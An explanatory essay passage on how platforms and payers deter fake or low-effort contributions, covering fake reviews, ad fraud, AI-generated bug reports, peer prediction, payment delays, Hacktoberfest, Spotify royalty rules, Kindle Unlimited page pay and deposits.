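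Shared reviewers were the most useful single kind of information for detecting sellers who buy reviews, but only slightly more useful than ratings and timing. Review wording missed far more of these sellers but wrongly flagged far fewer honest products. He and colleagues recommend checking for shared reviewers mainly because this method is harder to evade. A seller can ask for different wording or spread reviews out over time, but finding reviewers who don't also work for other sellers costs money.

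Suppose an established reviewer account costs $10. That adds 50 cents to the cost of each fake review if a cheat can use the account for 20 products, but $5 if the platform notices after two. Checking how accounts are used therefore makes faking more expensive even when the text costs nothing. Its advantage over checking the wording has probably grown since 2020, when people wrote most of these reviews themselves, though nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

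A platform may not know which sellers buy reviews, so He and colleagues also tried grouping products without that information. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those whose sellers appeared to buy reviews. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had no independent list of buyers. They identified likely buyers with a program they had trained, which used some of the same information as the grouping.

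#### What to do with a suspect

A false positive rate of 16% is too high for automatic bans. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews. On a site where only 50 of every 1,000 products had, the network check would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 153, so about four in five suspects would be innocent. (The true error rate may be lower, because some of the competing products may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing.)

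A ban would also let sellers hurt a competitor by buying five-star reviews for it and waiting for the platform to expel it. By the earlier figures, buying a five-star review for a $25 product would cost $27.37, the same as posting a bad review, and would do much more damage if it led to a ban. He and colleagues suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead, which takes away the profit from cheating and does less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

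Outsiders can also look for shared reviewers. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) describes a way to do this using only public data. The method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers that researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in Facebook groups. Regulators and journalists could use it without the platform's help, which matters if the platform does not want to find fake reviews.

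### Proof of purchase

A platform can also accept reviews only from people who have bought the product. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required a reviewer to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months.

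Hotels averaged 3.5 stars on TripAdvisor and nearly 4 on Expedia. This gap alone is weak evidence of fraud, because different people may use the two sites. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore checked whether the gap was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat.

Small hotel owners are probably more likely to post fake reviews than large hotel companies, because they have less to lose. A fake review helps only one hotel, but a company that gets caught may suffer at all of its hotels. When an executive at Ireland's Clare Inn asked for positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

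The reviews largely fitted this prediction. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 one- and two-star reviews on the site.

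These are differences between types of hotel, so they would leave out any cheating that all hotels did equally. They also depend on the assumption that users of the two sites feel the same way about, say, independent hotels. Still, a difference in taste would not easily explain why a hotel's reviews get worse when its neighbor has a small owner.

The negative reviews contrast with the Amazon research, which found sellers recruiting only positive reviewers. Sabotaging a competitor on Amazon means buying its product, but where nobody has to buy anything, attacking a competitor costs no more than praising oneself. A purchase requirement may therefore do more to stop sabotage than to stop self-promotion, because a hotel that books its own room gets most of the money back.

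Sellers can get around a proof-of-purchase requirement by refunding their reviewers. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* estimates that about one in eight five-star reviews marked as verified purchases on Amazon fits a pattern that suggests the reviewer was recruited, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. Proof of purchase is therefore associated with less cheating, but it is far from a guarantee that a review is honest.

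Requiring reviewers to book through the site also shuts out honest people. A guest who booked by phone can't review the hotel on Expedia. Hotels had almost three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia, though the sites' different purposes may explain much of the difference.

### A public list of sellers

Online advertisers often buy space through a chain of resellers. A dishonest reseller can offer space on CNN's website and then show the ad on a worthless site or not show it at all. The advertiser pays CNN's price, and the reseller doesn't need to fake any clicks.

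In 2017 the advertising industry's IAB Tech Lab introduced a simple defence called ads.txt. A website posts a public text file of that name listing the companies allowed to sell its ad space and its account number at each. Buyers can download the file and refuse offers from anyone else. The check is easy and reliable because normally only the website's owner can put a file at the site's address.

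The *Guardian*'s American edition tested the effect of enforcing the ads.txt list in early 2018 by buying ads on its own site, according to Digiday's *Guardian US test underlines need for advertisers to enforce ads.txt*. Working with Google and the advertising company MightyHive, it made each purchase twice, once with the list enforced and once without. With the list enforced, all the money went to the *Guardian*'s own ad space. Without it, 72% of the money for video ads went to unauthorized sellers, while 99% of the money for ordinary display ads still reached the *Guardian*. Perhaps video ads attract more fraud because they cost more.

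This result is unusually clear because the buyer was also the seller and could see exactly what arrived. But it covers one well-known publisher, and the effect on the whole market is much less certain. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, Bashir, Arshad and colleagues found that 62% of popular websites with auctioned ads had adopted the list by April 2019. Most of the ads they observed came from authorized sellers, though some large exchanges still bought from unauthorized ones. They could not measure how much fraud the list had prevented.

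The advertising company Taboola reported that websites with an ads.txt file had 11% higher revenue than those without one in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 6% higher in the United States (PPC Land's *Publishers that adopted Ads.txt saw a revenue uplift over those who didn't*). The comparison covered nearly 4,000 publishers over one month in late 2017. Taboola said the file was the only change on these sites, but publishers chose whether to adopt it, and early adopters may have been better run in other ways.

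Even a list this simple produces false positives. Bashir and colleagues found 2,381 different seller names in the files, 1,346 of which did not match any working web address. Some were misspellings, and a website that misspells a seller's name may lose legitimate sales through that seller.

The list also doesn't show whether a website deserves advertising. A site's operator can click on its ads and still publish an accurate file. AI has made it easy to produce whole sites, such as nbcsportz.com and 247bbcnews.com, that imitate real publishers. DoubleVerify, a company that sells fraud detection, found about 100 sites that had copied real publishers' ads.txt entries to look more trustworthy, according to Digiday's *'We're seeing an immense uplift in the scale'*. Gilit Saporta, DoubleVerify's head of fraud research, said AI had increased the scale of such schemes more than their sophistication.

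Media consultant Alessandro de Zanche argues in the same article that publishers, advertisers and agencies should have to prove their legal identity before they trade. Registering 1,000 companies is harder for a cheat than copying a text file 1,000 times.

### Identity and past record

Bug bounty platforms have begun to combine identity checks with limits based on past behavior. Bugcrowd tightened its rules in March 2026 in response to that month's surge of false reports. It now permanently bans accounts that submit reports in bulk without checking them, unless the owner appeals and proves that a single person runs the account. Anyone with ten invalid reports must prove their identity before sending more. Ten invalid reports in a row lead to a review, and Bugcrowd may suspend the account for 30 days if the reports came from unchecked automation.

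The threshold of ten invalid reports in a row separates good accounts from bad ones fairly well. A researcher whose reports are valid half the time has about a 0.1% chance that the first ten are all invalid. The chance is about 6% at a valid rate of 25%, HackerOne's average, and almost 20% at curl's 15%. For a cheat with a 1% chance of success per report, it is 90%. An honest beginner can easily end up under review, so it makes sense for the rule to trigger a human decision first.

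Without the identity check, a ban would achieve little. If each false report costs ten cents and has a 1% chance of earning $500, ten reports bring an expected profit of $49. Phone-verified accounts on many platforms cost between a few cents and about a dollar, so a cheat can use one until it is banned and then buy another. Bugcrowd writes that limits and penalties don't hold if the platform doesn't know who is submitting.

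Asking everyone for identification at the start would stop more cheats but might also put off honest researchers who prefer to stay anonymous. Bugcrowd waits until an account has submitted ten invalid reports, which spares most good researchers the trouble but lets cheats submit up to ten from each new account before they have to identify themselves. It reduces the damage by limiting how fast new researchers can submit, while people with a good record get more freedom and quicker reviews. Talented newcomers therefore have to wait even when their first reports are excellent.

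#### Testing the claim instead of the prose

Bugcrowd does not try to reject AI-written reports. Its researchers argue that detectors make too many mistakes and that some of the best security research now uses AI.

The company prefers that a report include a working demonstration of the flaw, like the reproducer Google now asks for, and that nobody spend time on the report until it does. This is a check on content, but it doesn't depend on how the report reads. A contributor who generates a demonstration that works on the real software has usually found a real flaw, which is what the company is paying for.

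Bugcrowd uses AI to sort the rest, mainly to spot duplicates, set priorities and send reports to the right reviewer. Sorting mistakes do less harm than a wrong rejection, because somebody will still eventually read a serious report that the software ranks too low, provided the queue doesn't grow faster than people can read.

The platform compares its situation to email spam, which became manageable after about a decade through identity checks, reputation, volume limits and filtering. It expects false bug reports to be harder to manage, because a person can recognize most spam at a glance.

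### When nobody knows the right answer

A survey company can't run a demonstration to find out whether someone enjoyed a meal. It could pay respondents for agreeing with one another, but that would encourage everyone to give the most common answer. Peer prediction also compares respondents, but it pays for each answer according to how much that answer improves a prediction of what another respondent said.

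Suppose half of a city's restaurants are good and half are bad. Diners enjoy 80% of meals at good restaurants and 20% at bad ones. If the payer knows nothing about a restaurant, the chance that a diner enjoyed a meal there is 50%. If one diner reports a good meal, the chance that the next one had a good meal too rises to 68%. The payer can then reward the first diner with

$10 × ln(new probability / old probability)

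using the probabilities of the answer that the second diner actually gave. If the two agree, the first diner earns $3.07. If they disagree, the first diner loses $4.46, which the payer can subtract from a basic fee.

Honest diners agree 68% of the time, so they gain 66 cents on average. People who never went and answer at random agree only half the time and lose 69 cents on average, as do people who say every meal was good. The payer doesn't need to find out which restaurants are good.

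Written answers are harder to score because there are countless possible answers, each with its own probability. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate these probabilities. One version of the method also reduces the reward for low-effort answers, so that careful ones stand out more. The proofs assume that the model's predictions closely match how people answer, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

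*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the same principle to evaluate language models. A separate model predicts one source's answer to a new question, using both sources' answers to earlier questions. The other source scores higher if including its answer to the new question improves the prediction.

All of this works only if people agree because they have seen the same thing. Suppose some respondents stay at home and ask the same chatbot, which guesses from the restaurant's name and is right no more often than a coin toss. It gives them all the same guess, so any two of them agree every time and earn $3.07 each, almost five times what honest diners earn on average.

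The chatbot users earn less when the payer compares their answers with those of honest diners. But if the payer keeps the same rule and more than about 26% of respondents use the chatbot, asking it pays better than eating at the restaurant, even before counting the price of the meal. Above that share, the payments draw people away from honest work. Ordinary collusion has the same effect, but it requires people to find one another and agree on their answers, whereas users of the same model coordinate without knowing it.

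*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to paid workers who may be using language models. One possible defence is for the payer to give a chatbot the same task and reward only agreement between workers that the chatbot's answer doesn't explain, so that copying the chatbot would earn nothing.

The payer would have to guess which model people use and how they prompt it. A program like Westwood's, which answers as a different invented person each time, would make that difficult. The defence would also work badly on easy questions, because if careful people and the chatbot nearly always give the same correct answer, the payer has almost no way to tell who did the work.

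## Payment terms that deter false contributions

A payer who can't tell which contributors did the work can still change when it pays, what it pays for and what a contributor stands to lose. Ad networks already use the least targeted approach, which is to pay every website less, according to George Mason University. But this tends to drive out honest contributors before cheats, so a good payment term is one that hurts cheats much more than honest contributors.

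### Paying later

A merchant that catches a dishonest affiliate usually expels it and withholds the current month's commission. It rarely recovers earlier payments, because court judgments against many affiliates can't be collected. In *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, Edelman points out that such an affiliate might as well try to cheat, since it profits if it escapes detection and earns nothing if caught. In 2008 he proposed paying affiliates in arrears, which gives the merchant more time to find fraud and more unpaid commission to withhold when it does.

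Edelman supposes that a merchant has a 0.5 chance of catching a cheat within one month and a 0.8 chance within three. Take a cheat who earns $100 a month in commission and spends $30 a month on traffic, for example by paying an adware company. With monthly payment, the first month brings an expected profit of

0.5 × $100 − $30 = $20

If the merchant holds back three months of commission, the expected profit over the three months is

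0.2 × $300 − $90 = −$30

In general, cheating is unprofitable when a cheat's costs, as a share of income, exceed the chance of escaping detection. Monthly payment deters cheats who spend more than $50 to earn $100, and the three-month delay deters those who spend more than $20.

The second calculation assumes the cheat keeps spending for all three months. A cheat that learns early that the merchant has caught it will stop, which lowers its expected costs from $90 to between $51 and $60, depending on when the merchant catches it. The scheme then breaks even or earns up to $9. A merchant that wants the full deterrent should therefore wait until payday to tell cheats it has caught them.

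Delaying payment also makes honest affiliates wait for their money, so Edelman would pay them a bonus. Suppose a network pays out $100,000 a month, $10,000 of it to cheats, and a delay removes 71% of the fraud. That saves $7,100, enough for a bonus of almost 8% on the $90,000 that honest affiliates earn. An affiliate that can borrow at 2% a month needs only about 4% to make up for waiting two extra months. An affiliate that buys advertising up front and can't borrow may need far more.

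*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) estimates that by delaying payment to its affiliates, a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of fraud without reducing its profit. The network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007, and the delay would have been two to four months, according to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*. The estimate comes from a model. The network did not try the delay, and nobody measured how many honest affiliates would have stayed.

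In the Chief Marketer article, a former sales director at an ad network predicts that few affiliates would accept delayed payment. He or she argues that affiliates have little loyalty and would move to a competitor that paid sooner, so a delay could work only if every advertiser adopted it. Payment terms at the time weaken this objection. Edelman's 2008 survey found that LinkShare paid weekly while Amazon paid about 60 days after the end of each month, and Amazon still had affiliates. But Amazon is unusually attractive to affiliates, and a small network might not have survived the same terms.

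The article also warns that an advertiser short of money could call good sales fraudulent. A longer delay makes this more tempting, because the advertiser holds more of the affiliate's money. Affiliates would need protection, such as an outside arbiter.

*Affiliate Marketing Abuses* (Edelman, 2012) suggests concentrating the delay on affiliates that are new or suspicious. This gives an expelled cheat less reason to return under a new name, since each new account has to wait again. In 2008, several networks instead paid their biggest earners fastest. Clickbooth, for example, paid weekly to affiliates that earned more than $5,000 a week. eBay's two highest-paid affiliates were both cheats, so high earnings are a poor reason to shorten the wait.

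Delay works less well when false contributions cost nothing to make. If the cheat in the example had no expenses, it would still expect $60 from the three months under delayed payment, compared with $90 to $120 under monthly payment, so it would have no reason to stop. In that case, delay alone can deter a cheat only if the merchant is almost certain to catch it or if replacing each account costs enough.

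### Sharing revenue instead of paying per click

An ad network can pay a website a fixed amount per click or a share of what advertisers pay. The two can give websites the same income if the choice between them doesn't change how much anyone cheats. Wilbur and Zhu prove in their Proposition 2 that revenue sharing reduces inflationary click fraud, because advertisers who expect false clicks bid less and the website shares the lost revenue.

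With fixed pay, a website adds false clicks until the next one costs as much as it earns, w. With a share φ of the advertiser's price b, it stops when

φb + φ(n + r) × b′ = c′(r)

Here n and r are the website's own real and false clicks, c′(r) is again the cost of one more false click, and b′ is the change in the price when the website adds a false click. Since b′ is negative, the left side is smaller than φb, and the website stops adding false clicks sooner. The website only needs to know that false clicks lower the price, not by how much.

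When advertisers know the amount of fraud, the left side simplifies to

φb × (1 − m)

where m is the website's share of all clicks on the ad. Suppose an ad gets 1,000 clicks at $2 each and websites receive 68%, or $1.36 per click. A website that supplies half of the clicks gains only about 68 cents from a false one, because it also lowers the price of its other clicks. A website that supplies ten of the 1,000 gains about $1.35, almost as much as with fixed pay.

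The effect is therefore weak when an ad appears on many websites, since each one gets the full benefit of its false clicks but shares the damage with the others. Advertisers could solve this by bidding separately for each website, which would then bear all the damage from its own false clicks and earn nothing from them. But advertisers would have to notice the fraud, and they often can't.

AdSense already shares revenue, and music streaming pays in a similar way. A musician's false plays lower the rate for all plays, including the musician's own genuine ones, but Michael Smith had almost no genuine plays on which to lose income. Revenue sharing may also leave honest websites worse off, because fraud on other sites lowers their income, whereas with fixed pay the network absorbs the loss. Wilbur and Zhu's result is purely theoretical, and they did not measure fraud or honest participation.

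### Paying per sale

If a merchant pays only for sales, false clicks earn nothing. But cheats can still claim credit for sales that would have happened anyway, as Shawn Hogan did at eBay. Harvard Business Review's *The Online Ad Scams Every Marketer Should Watch Out For* (2015) compares such cheats to someone hired to hand out leaflets who stands at the shop's door.

Such fraud is common. Edelman and Brandi found at least one suspect affiliate at 54% of the merchants they tested (2,446 of 4,523), even though they searched each only briefly. They didn't measure whether honest affiliates joined or left, so their study can't show whether paying per sale attracts better partners than paying per click.

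How well commission terms deter false orders depends largely on what counts as a sale. The department store Nordstrom paid commission to a rebate site called FatWallet even when an order was later cancelled, and FatWallet passed most of the money to the shopper. Nordstrom had banned two brothers, Andrew and Allen Chiu, so they knew it would cancel their orders. In 2010 and 2011 they placed 4,000 orders worth about $23.7 million. Nordstrom charged them nothing but paid FatWallet about $2 million, of which the brothers received $1.1 million. They were sentenced to 24 months in prison. Nordstrom could have prevented this by paying commission only after it shipped the goods.

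Another important term is how long an affiliate can claim credit after sending a customer, often seven to 30 days. Suppose a cheat secretly places cookies on 100,000 computers, and 1% of their owners would have bought from the merchant within 30 days anyway. At a commission of $5 per sale, the cheat collects $5,000. If the merchant allows only seven days, the cheat collects about $1,200. But honest affiliates also lose their commission on customers who take two weeks to decide, which may matter more for furniture than for books.

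Payment per sale also lets advertisers cheat by underreporting sales, because the website usually doesn't know how many they made. In *A Hybrid Method to Detect Deflation Fraud in Cost-Per-Action Online Advertising*, Ding calls this the main obstacle to wider use of payment per sale and proposes detecting it with cryptography and the help of a few users. When Google tested payment per action in 2007, it required advertisers to track results with Google's own software. Wilbur and Zhu suspect that a search engine with that much information could work out how to charge advertisers the most they would pay.

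The website takes on more risk even when the advertiser is honest, because it may send 1,000 interested readers to a shop with a confusing checkout page and earn nothing. Payment per sale therefore suits websites that can choose their advertisers carefully and wait for results, and small websites may struggle to do either.

### Paying only for accepted work

A scheme can also let the people who receive contributions decide which ones count. The cloud computing company DigitalOcean made this change midway through the 2020 Hacktoberfest, an annual event that rewards people for contributing to open-source software. Anyone who submitted four pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that October could earn a T-shirt.

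*Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* reports that a YouTube video that year showed how to earn the shirt with trivial changes, and that thousands of people learned from it. Many added a useless comment or incorrect punctuation. A maintainer quoted by InfoQ (2020) worked with colleagues to close 11 spam pull requests on a single project in one day, each of which had notified the project's 485 followers. Projects could not opt out. On the blog domenic.me (2020), the same maintainer called on DigitalOcean to end the event and suggested that any relaunch include only projects that opted in.

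On October 3, DigitalOcean (2020) changed the rules so that pull requests counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged or approved them, or if a maintainer in any project had labelled them as accepted. The table shows what happened to that year's pull requests, based on numbers DigitalOcean published in November. The percentages are shares of its total of 621,104.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Share |
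|---|---|---|
| Qualified before the new rules | 114,944 | 19% |
| Merged, approved or labelled as accepted | 269,331 | 43% |
| Sent to projects that had not opted in | 172,599 | 28% |
| Not accepted by a maintainer | 34,595 | 6% |
| Sent to projects that DigitalOcean excluded | 17,260 | 3% |
| Labelled as spam or invalid | 9,598 | 2% |

The spam label covers only 2%, but this is a poor measure of how much spam there was, because maintainers outside the event had little reason to label anything. Pull requests also slowed after the change, from at least 38,000 a day in the first three days or so to at most 18,000 a day over the next four weeks. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because people are keenest at the start.

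Maintainers kept accepting good contributions after the new rules made bad ones worthless. The number of projects that had opted in rose from about 2,000 on October 3 to about 63,000 by the end of the month. In 2021 maintainers accepted 294,451 pull requests, 9% more than under the new rules in 2020. They reported better quality, although fewer people took part. These figures come from the organizer, but they are the closest thing to a measurement of honest participation for any of the payment terms discussed here.

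Some of the accepted contributions may still be false. Some participants set up fake projects and approved their friends' pull requests, so an acceptance rule is only as reliable as the people applying it. DigitalOcean excluded some projects, gave the public a way to report cheating and began banning repeat spammers.

The rule spares maintainers who don't opt in, but those who do still have to read every contribution. Someone who fixed a real bug in a project that had not joined could not earn anything for it unless a maintainer noticed the fix and applied the label.

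### Minimums and charges at Spotify

Spotify has tried to make false plays less profitable with minimum requirements for payment and a fine. Since April 2024, a recording has earned a share of the royalty pool only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. The recording also needs a minimum number of listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that cheats can't aim for it.

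Spotify said the minimum would stop uploaders from earning "pennies from an extremely high volume of tracks" (Hypebeast's *Spotify Has a New System for Paying Streaming Royalties* (2023)). The minimum forces a cheat to concentrate false plays on fewer songs, where they are easier to notice, but the cheat can still spread them widely. Smith estimated that his 1,040 accounts could produce about 241 million plays a year, enough for 241,000 songs to reach the minimum. McEvoy describes cheats who play each generated song a few thousand times, which already exceeds it.

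Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays also makes the thousandth play worth far more than the others. At 0.3 cents a play, a song with 999 plays earns nothing and one with 1,000 earns $3. A musician stuck at 950 could gain $3 from 50 false plays, which would earn only 15 cents without the minimum. Spotify says it doesn't count the false plays it detects, but the rule gives some otherwise honest musicians a new reason to buy a few.

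#### Who loses the small payments

Songs below the minimum of 1,000 streams a year account for about 0.5% of plays, and each earned two cents a month on average, according to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*. These figures lead to different estimates of the total money involved. Half a percent of a royalty pool of more than $10 billion is about $50 million a year. But Spotify says there are "tens of millions" of these songs, and even 90 million of them at two cents a month would earn only about $22 million a year. That money now goes to songs with more plays.

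Spotify argues that such small payments often never reached musicians, because distributors set a minimum withdrawal, usually between $2 and $50, and banks charge fees. This is a good argument for a musician with one little-played song, but a much weaker one for a musician with a large catalogue. A musician with 100 songs that each get 900 plays a year has 90,000 plays, worth $270 at 0.3 cents each, and now receives nothing, while a musician with 90,000 plays of a single song keeps the full $270. *Spotify’s Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business* (Castle, 2025) argues that the rule disproportionately harms independent musicians and small rights holders, and that fraud is mostly a pretext.

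Mass uploading has continued. In October 2026 Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million tracks it considered spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year (EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026)). It also said it had removed more than 75 million tracks, but not over what period. Uploads can keep growing while the income from them falls, so these figures don't prove that the minimum failed. Spotify has not published how much false income the minimum prevented or how many honest musicians stopped uploading.

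#### Fining the distributor

Spotify also charges labels and distributors €10 a month for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. Distribution executives put the threshold at more than 90% of a track's plays, according to Hapilos' *Spotify Plans to Charge for...*. Spotify can collect from a distributor even when the cheat can't pay, because the distributor has assets and a continuing relationship with Spotify. The distributor then has to recover the money, which TuneCore does by taking it from the customer's balance or saved payment method.

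A fine per track is well aimed at someone who spreads false plays over many songs. If a track would earn €5 a month from false plays and Spotify merely refused to pay for the ones it caught, cheating would be profitable at any detection rate below 100%, as long as the plays cost nothing. With the fine, the expected profit at a detection rate of q is

€5 × (1 − q) − €10 × q

which is negative once q is above one-third. A cheat with 10,000 such tracks risks fines of up to €100,000 a month, although a distributor may find it hard to collect them from a stranger with an empty debit card.

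EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* reports that innocent artists have had to pay the fine after somebody added their songs to playlists run by bots without their knowledge. Little-known musicians are most at risk. False plays exceed 90% of the total once there are more than nine for every real one, so a song with 50 real plays a month passes that threshold after about 450 false ones, while a song with 50,000 would need about 450,000. A rival could cheaply trigger the fine on purpose.

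EmuBands, a distributor, advises musicians to check their data often and report anything odd, because this improves their chances of avoiding or appealing the fine. So musicians harmed by fraud now do some of the work of detecting it.

### A different unit at Kindle Unlimited

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited lets subscribers borrow e-books and pays self-published authors from a pooled fund. Until July 2015, an author earned the same fee for a book of any length once a reader got past 10% of it (Fortune, 2015). A reader reached that point after one page of a ten-page pamphlet or 40 pages of a 400-page novel. Amazon then began to pay for each page a customer read for the first time. It presented the change as fairer to authors of longer books, according to BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy*.

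The last fee per loan was $1.35, and readers read an average of 228 pages per loan (*228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited* (2015)), which works out to about 0.6 cents a page. The table applies that rate to books that a customer reads in full.

| Length of book | Old fee | Payment by the page |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | $1.35 | $0.06 |
| 228 pages | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| 400 pages | $1.35 | $2.37 |
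| 3,000 pages | $1.35 | $17.76 |

The change made it pointless to flood the service with pamphlets, but it also made a fake reader of a very long book worth 13 times as much as before. Cheats responded by padding books with repeated or unrelated text. Amazon at first judged how much someone had read by the furthest point they reached, so a link from the first page to the last could earn payment for the whole book. Amazon later limited payment to 3,000 pages per reader for each book.

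When Amazon counted pages, it could observe only a position in a file, which was easy to fake. Page counts are therefore a weaker measure of reading, which is what subscribers value, than they seem. Paying by the page also rewards padding, which a language model now does for free.

Honest authors of short books lost income because of the change. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* warned that the change could slash the earnings of entire classes of authors. The published payment rates don't show how many of these authors left, or how much of the fund went to cheats before and after the change.

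### Deposits and entry fees

Payment in arrears threatens a cheat with the loss of its work, which is a weak threat if software did the work. A deposit threatens it with the loss of money instead. The contributor pays the deposit with each submission and gets it back if the payer accepts the work. Submitting is then worthwhile if

p × R > c + (1 − p) × d

where d is the deposit and, as before, p is the chance of acceptance, R the reward and c the cost of the submission. Take the earlier bug bounty with a $500 reward and a deposit of $10. A cheat whose reports cost ten cents each and have a 1% chance of success expected a profit of $4.90 from each. With the deposit, it expects to lose $5.00. A researcher with a 90% chance expects to lose only $1 of the deposit, which leaves $449 for a day's work worth $400.

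Cutting the reward could not separate the cheat from the researcher as well as a refundable deposit does. The company would have to lower the reward below $10 to make the cheat's reports unprofitable. A nonrefundable $10 fee would also stop the cheat, but the researcher would lose the full $10 on every report. Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide who gets it back.

App stores charge developers an entry fee, which is $25 once for Google's Android store and $99 a year for Apple's. A fee per account discourages people from opening hundreds of accounts but doesn't limit what each one submits. Some economics and finance journals charge for each submission, which is closer to the bug bounty example, since experts have to read every paper. These examples show that contributors will sometimes pay to be considered, but not how many honest people stay away. Nobody seems to have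 measured that for bug reports or survey answers.

A charge would probably deter some people who have valid reports to submit. Someone whose reports are valid 15% of the time, the recent rate at curl, has a 44% chance that the first five are all invalid. They would then lose $50 before earning anything, which is a minor annoyance in California but a serious loss in many other places. Others have no convenient way to send money abroad. curl decided against charging partly for reasons like these.

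A deposit also gives the payer a reason to reject good work, because the payer then keeps both the deposit and the reward. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove part of this incentive. The payer could also keep deposits only from people who clearly hadn't checked their work and refund those who made honest mistakes, though someone would have to decide which contributors had been careless.

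A deposit also doesn't stop people who overestimate their chances. Someone who believes that a worthless AI-generated report has a 50% chance of winning $500 will risk a $10 deposit. But they may learn more from losing the deposit than from a polite rejection, and they will probably give up sooner.

### Ending payment

A payer who stops paying removes the financial motive for false contributions completely, but this makes sense only if enough honest people will contribute for nothing. An example shows what "enough" means. Suppose a company values each real flaw at $2,000 and pays a $1,000 reward. It receives 50 real reports and 950 false ones, and each false report takes $50 of staff time to reject. Its net gain is

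50 × $1,000 − 950 × $50 = $2,500

Without rewards, the company receives only 15 real reports and 50 false ones. It keeps the whole $2,000 from each real flaw, for a total of $30,000, and the false reports cost it $2,500, so it gains $27,500. The company is much better off despite losing 70% of its real reports. If the reward had attracted fewer than 450 false reports, the company would have done better to keep paying rewards.

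This calculation includes only the company's gains. The company's users are less safe if the missing 35 flaws stay unfixed, and a researcher who gets no reward may sell a serious flaw to someone who will exploit it.

Unpaid contributors are most likely to suffice when they gain something else from contributing and the work now takes little effort. curl fits this description and is one of the few cases with some evidence on honest participation. Real reports increased after its rewards ended, though probably because AI models had improved. Hacktoberfest also fits, since people had improved open-source software for decades before it offered T-shirts. Its organizers later put less emphasis on the shirts.

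Websites have no comparable reason to host ads for free. Survey companies would find some unpaid volunteers, mostly people with strong feelings about the subject. Even if all their answers were genuine, they could still give a misleading picture of what everyone else thinks.
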